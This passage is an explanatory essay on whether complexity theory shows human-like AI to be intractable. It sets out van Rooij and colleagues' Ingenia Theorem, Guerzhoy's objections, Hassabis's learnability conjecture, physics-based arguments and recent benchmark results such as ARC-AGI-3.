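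To state this exactly, let D be the distribution of situations and behaviours, B the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ the set of those a human might display in situation s, which is a string of n bits. Given a number K and a way of sampling from D, Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, at most K bits long, such that

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The method may fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, but for large n they must not fall below 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. K stands for the memory available to store the program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They reason that if the problem is intractable for Dr. Ingenia, it is also intractable for real engineers, who work under worse conditions.

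### The reduction

The proof starts from an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive a number k and random strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1. We also know that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of at most k bits, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to say which is true.

In 2022, Hirahara published a proof that telling the two possibilities apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. This means that a fast method for telling them apart would give a fast method for every NP problem, including the guest-list problem.

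If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. We would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, run the method many times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will very probably find a program that beats chance. If no program of at most k bits beats chance, the method cannot return one that does, because its programs are limited to k bits.

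Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and call this the Ingenia Theorem. Like the cryptographic results, the theorem depends on an unproved conjecture, in this case that no fast algorithm, even a randomised one, solves every NP problem.

The proof depends on the limit on program length. Even if no program of k bits beats chance, a longer one might, and a method free to return it would ruin the test. This is a real restriction, because engineers seldom need the shortest program that works. Kearns and Valiant's theorem has no such restriction, but it assumes that problems like factoring are hard. Basing the hardness of learning on NP-hardness instead has been a challenge for decades, according to Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*.

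### Which behaviour the theorem covers

Because of the theorem, Van Rooij and colleagues expect any AI system built in the next few decades to be at best a "decoy", which looks human but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They also reject modelling cognition piece by piece, because engineers who could quickly build and combine the pieces would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

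The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputes these conclusions in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that the proof runs Dr. Ingenia's method on strings and labels that have nothing to do with people. The proof succeeds only if the method works on them, so the appendix to the original paper requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", as long as a fast program can generate the samples. The theorem therefore rules out a fast method that works on every such distribution. A method that worked on human behaviour but failed on Hirahara's artificial examples would not contradict it.

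Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with labels, every step of the proof stays the same, and it would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also show that it is intractable to learn whether an image is darker or brighter than mid-grey, which is easy.

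This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Perfect data and a low standard do make it easier, but it is harder in that the method must cope with every distribution, while real engineers only have to cope with one kind of distribution.

Van Rooij and colleagues have reasons to think human behaviour is extremely varied. People can apply any belief they hold to any new problem, can in principle have infinitely many thoughts, and can carry out any computation with pen and paper. If human behaviour includes the results of arbitrary programs, it might be nearly as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution.

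Guerzhoy doubts that this defence works. People cannot run long programs in their heads. If they work on paper and the data include what they write, the intermediate steps make the program easier to learn. If the data omit those steps, the problem may be hard only because somebody has hidden the relevant information. Most of the complicated algorithms people follow probably also exist as computer code, which could be included in the training data.

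He gives the example of someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Nobody can predict the encrypted text without the key. But this doesn't make the person hard to imitate under the formal definition of AI-by-Learning, which requires a program to produce something a person might have written, not to predict what a particular person wrote. With a random key, any string of the right length qualifies, so a program that printed random letters would pass.

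Van Rooij and Guest restated their position in 2026, in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij saying that AI systems can "never" be trained to reach human-level cognition, and that even with astronomical resources companies "won't even be able to get close". These claims go further than the 2024 paper's forecast about the next few decades. The university's account does not mention Guerzhoy's objection, which also appeared in 2026, in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

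Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claimed proof that human-like AI is infeasible. It does not show that such AI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

### One guest list and all guest lists

The guest-list problem, which computer scientists call satisfiability, shows that a problem can be hard in general but much easier in the cases at hand. It is NP-hard, but that describes its worst-case difficulty, which requires only a few difficult lists at each size.

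Some families of lists are easy. Suppose every condition involves only two guests, such as "if Ann comes, Bob must come" or "Carol and Dan cannot both come". We suppose that Ann comes and follow the consequences from guest to guest. If they lead to a contradiction, we suppose that she stays away and try again. If both lead to a contradiction, no guest list works. Otherwise we keep the decisions that caused no contradiction and turn to a guest whose attendance is still undecided. We never need to revisit an earlier decision, so 100 guests need at most 200 trials. Guerzhoy uses this special case, known as 2-SAT, to illustrate his point that human behaviour belongs to a hard class but may have structure that makes it easy.

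Average-case hardness depends on how the conditions are generated. Suppose there are 100 guests and 1,000 conditions, each of which forbids one random combination of who comes and who stays away among three randomly chosen guests. A given guest list satisfies one such condition with probability 7/8, and all 1,000 with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ guest lists, so the expected number that satisfy every condition is about 2⁻⁹³. Someone who answered "impossible" without reading the conditions would be wrong less than once in 10²⁷ times, although the problem is NP-hard in the worst case.

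Other ways of generating problems may produce hard ones nearly every time, as ciphers are meant to. No one knows whether any NP problem is hard on average. Hirahara and Nanashima show in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that this is equivalent to a question about learning, namely whether it is hard on average to estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts noisy labels well.

A single guest list cannot be hard in this sense, because the right answer is either yes or no, and one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives it immediately. Human behaviour raises the same difficulty, because it is one distribution, and some program has the right behaviour built in. To prove that learning it is intractable, we would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour for situations of every size n, including sizes no human will ever face. Nobody has such a definition,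 and Guerzhoy lists this as the first obstacle to repairing the proof.

### Evolution and childhood

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also argues that the existence of people is evidence against intractability. If people are physical systems, a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. Anyone who thinks producing such creatures is intractable must then believe either that P = NP, meaning all NP problems have fast algorithms, or that an exponentially unlikely event happened.

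This argument is weaker than it looks, because finding some solution can be much easier than finding a particular one. Evolution did not have to match a target, since whatever intelligent species it produced would have counted as the standard for its own behaviour. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate a species that already exists.

A better example is a child, who learns to behave like the people around her within about twenty years, largely by observing and interacting with them. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation and allow Dr. Ingenia any method, which could include simulating a child's brain. If no efficient learner could learn human behaviour, children couldn't either, unless they were born with most of it. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which limits how much can be built in, though a small program can still be very hard to find.

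So at the scale of human life, some learners with the right inductive biases succeed, as children do. Whether engineers can find such a learner is still an open question. Evolution took billions of years to produce the biases children have, and nobody knows how much of that search was necessary.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture that December, he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer, can efficiently discover and model any pattern that can be generated or found in nature.

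A typical protein could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many for any computer to try. Yet proteins in cells often fold within milliseconds, and AlphaFold learned to predict their shapes from known examples. In interviews in 2025, Hassabis suggested that natural problems like this can be learned because natural things have survived some process of selection. Evolution has shaped living things, weather has shaped mountains, and gravity has left planets in stable orbits. He thinks such processes leave structure that a learner can use, while an artificial problem such as factoring a large number may have none.

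A natural process is not learnable just because it is fast. Ciphers are fast too, and the machines that run them obey the same physical laws as proteins. If secure ciphers exist and everything physical counts as nature, the conjecture is false. It therefore depends on selection leaving learnable structure. Proteins fit this idea well, but they are a favourable example, since a protein that did not fold reliably would usually be useless to the organism. Most random chains of amino acids do not settle into one definite shape.

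### Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick on physics

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick made a more detailed case in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017). They argued that neural networks of modest size succeed on problems with an enormous number of possible inputs because the laws of physics allow only a tiny fraction of the functions one could write down.

A table giving the probability of every possible image of a million black or white pixels would need 2^1,000,000 entries. Physicists usually write such a probability as e^(−H), up to a constant factor, where H is a formula for the system's energy. In the basic laws of physics, H is a polynomial of low degree, typically between two and four. A polynomial of degree two in a million variables has about 500 billion coefficients. If each pixel interacts only with its eight neighbours, about five million coefficients remain. If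 the same law also holds everywhere in the image, about half a dozen are enough.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick showed that small networks can calculate such polynomials, because four artificial neurons can approximate the product of two numbers as closely as we like. They also explained why extra layers help. Multiplying 20 numbers takes about a million neurons in a single layer, but only about 80 if the network multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results, and so on. Many natural processes also build up complicated results in a series of simple steps, which suits a network with many layers.

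This explains how a small network can represent a natural pattern. It does not guarantee that training will find that network. A low-degree polynomial can also describe a very hard problem. Take the condition "if Ann and Bob come, then Carol or Dan must come too", and let each letter be 1 if that guest comes and 0 if not. The expression

A × B × (1 − C) × (1 − D)

equals 1 if the guests break the condition and 0 if they keep it. If we add up one such expression for every condition, we get an energy of degree four, which is zero exactly when a guest list satisfies everyone. Finding the state of lowest energy is then the guest-list problem.

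Some real materials present this kind of difficulty. In a spin glass, a magnet with irregular forces between its atoms, finding the state of lowest energy is NP-hard even if each atom affects only its neighbours. But when a spin glass cools, it gets stuck in one of many states with fairly low energy instead of reaching the lowest. To predict the material's behaviour, a learner has to know what usually happens to it, but does not have to find the state of lowest energy.

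### Chaos, codes and brains

Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, are another common counterexample to Hassabis's conjecture. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and today's measurements are a thousand times more accurate than the forecast needs to be. After ten doublings, or 20 days, the forecast is useless. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only 20 days, and a forecast for a year ahead would need measurements about 10⁵² times more accurate than today's.

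However, chaos limits what anyone can measure and does not make the pattern hard to find. A learner may discover the laws of the weather and predict the usual rainfall in June without being able to predict rain on a particular day next June. The universal predictor also only has to give the right probabilities, so being unable to predict the exact outcome of a chaotic process need not count as a failure of learning.

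Encrypted data are a stronger counterexample, because the learner lacks only the time to decode them. A quantum computer that factors large numbers quickly may be another. If no ordinary computer can do the same, its results are a physical pattern that no efficient classical algorithm can reproduce. Hassabis could exclude both as products of engineering, but the conjecture would then cover only part of the physical world, and the boundary of that part would be hard to define.

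Brains may be a natural example of a hard learning problem. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that, under certain conditions, complexity makes it impossible to explain a system in terms of its parts, even if the system consists only of those parts. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, extends the argument to neuroscience, where reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour have been hard to find. Both papers argue that nature could contain such barriers. But methodological problems, which Ozkirli also discusses, could explain why the links have been hard to find, so this difficulty is not yet evidence that a brain is as hard to read as a cipher.

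We can ask whether particular data are learnable without first settling what counts as natural. Hirahara and Nanashima have characterised, without any unproved assumption, the sources on which efficient prediction is possible. Their criterion is prequential compression, in which each new symbol is encoded using a prediction based on the earlier ones. They also constructed an efficient predictor that does as well as any other efficient algorithm. This makes the question partly empirical. If an efficient program can compress a kind of data in this way, the data have a pattern that a fast learner can use. If every known program fails, the data may be random or may have a pattern that nobody has found.

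### What AI progress can test

The research blog Computational Complexity has argued that practice is already closer to the optimistic view. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that advances in AI and other computing have brought us to "Optiland", a world with most of the practical benefits of P = NP but unbreakable codes. The theorems about ciphers allow for such a world.

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems' performance could not scale up to situations of human complexity. A recent result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve in full, looks like a direct challenge to that prediction. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, using the standard software that connects a model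 to the puzzles.

No score of this kind, not even 100% on every test ever devised, can refute the Ingenia Theorem. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as n increases without limit, for a method that must work on every distribution, while each test has a fixed size and covers one kind of problem.

The same gap prevents the theorem from predicting the results of tests. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern limiting behaviour and fully general solutions. That goes too far, since everyone who uses encryption relies on a problem being hard at a particular size. But cryptographers judge the strength of a 128-bit key by estimating how long the best known attacks would take, not by inferring it from a theorem about large n. Van Rooij and colleagues have no comparable estimate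 for human behaviour.

Their practical forecast is therefore a separate, empirical claim, and AI progress does bear on it. If the resources needed for learning doubled with each extra bit needed to describe a situation, going from 1,000 bits to 2,000 would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the resources. Between 2020 and 2024, language models went from taking in a few pages of text at a time to whole books. They do not use all of that text equally well, but this growth is hard to reconcile with an exponential increase in the resources needed, at least for the kinds of situation that people write about.

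Current systems also seem to meet the low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set, at least in ordinary conversation. A chatbot's answer to a question is usually something a person might have written, which is almost never true of a random string of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that current systems meet the standard, but their formal definition requires success only for sufficiently large n, so no finite test can show whether a system meets it.

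The best reply from van Rooij and colleagues is that solving puzzles is different from being human-like. A machine may reach the right answer by a route no person would take, and make mistakes no person would make. They cite cases in which systems seemed human until researchers tested them more rigorously, and they expect this to keep happening. ARC-AGI-3 fitted that pattern in March, when systems that were impressive elsewhere solved almost none of it. The higher scores by September fit it less well. If every success only shows that the test was not rigorous enough, no result could count against the forecast. To make it testable, they would have to name a kind of human behaviour and a level of accuracy that they expect machines not to reach by a stated date.
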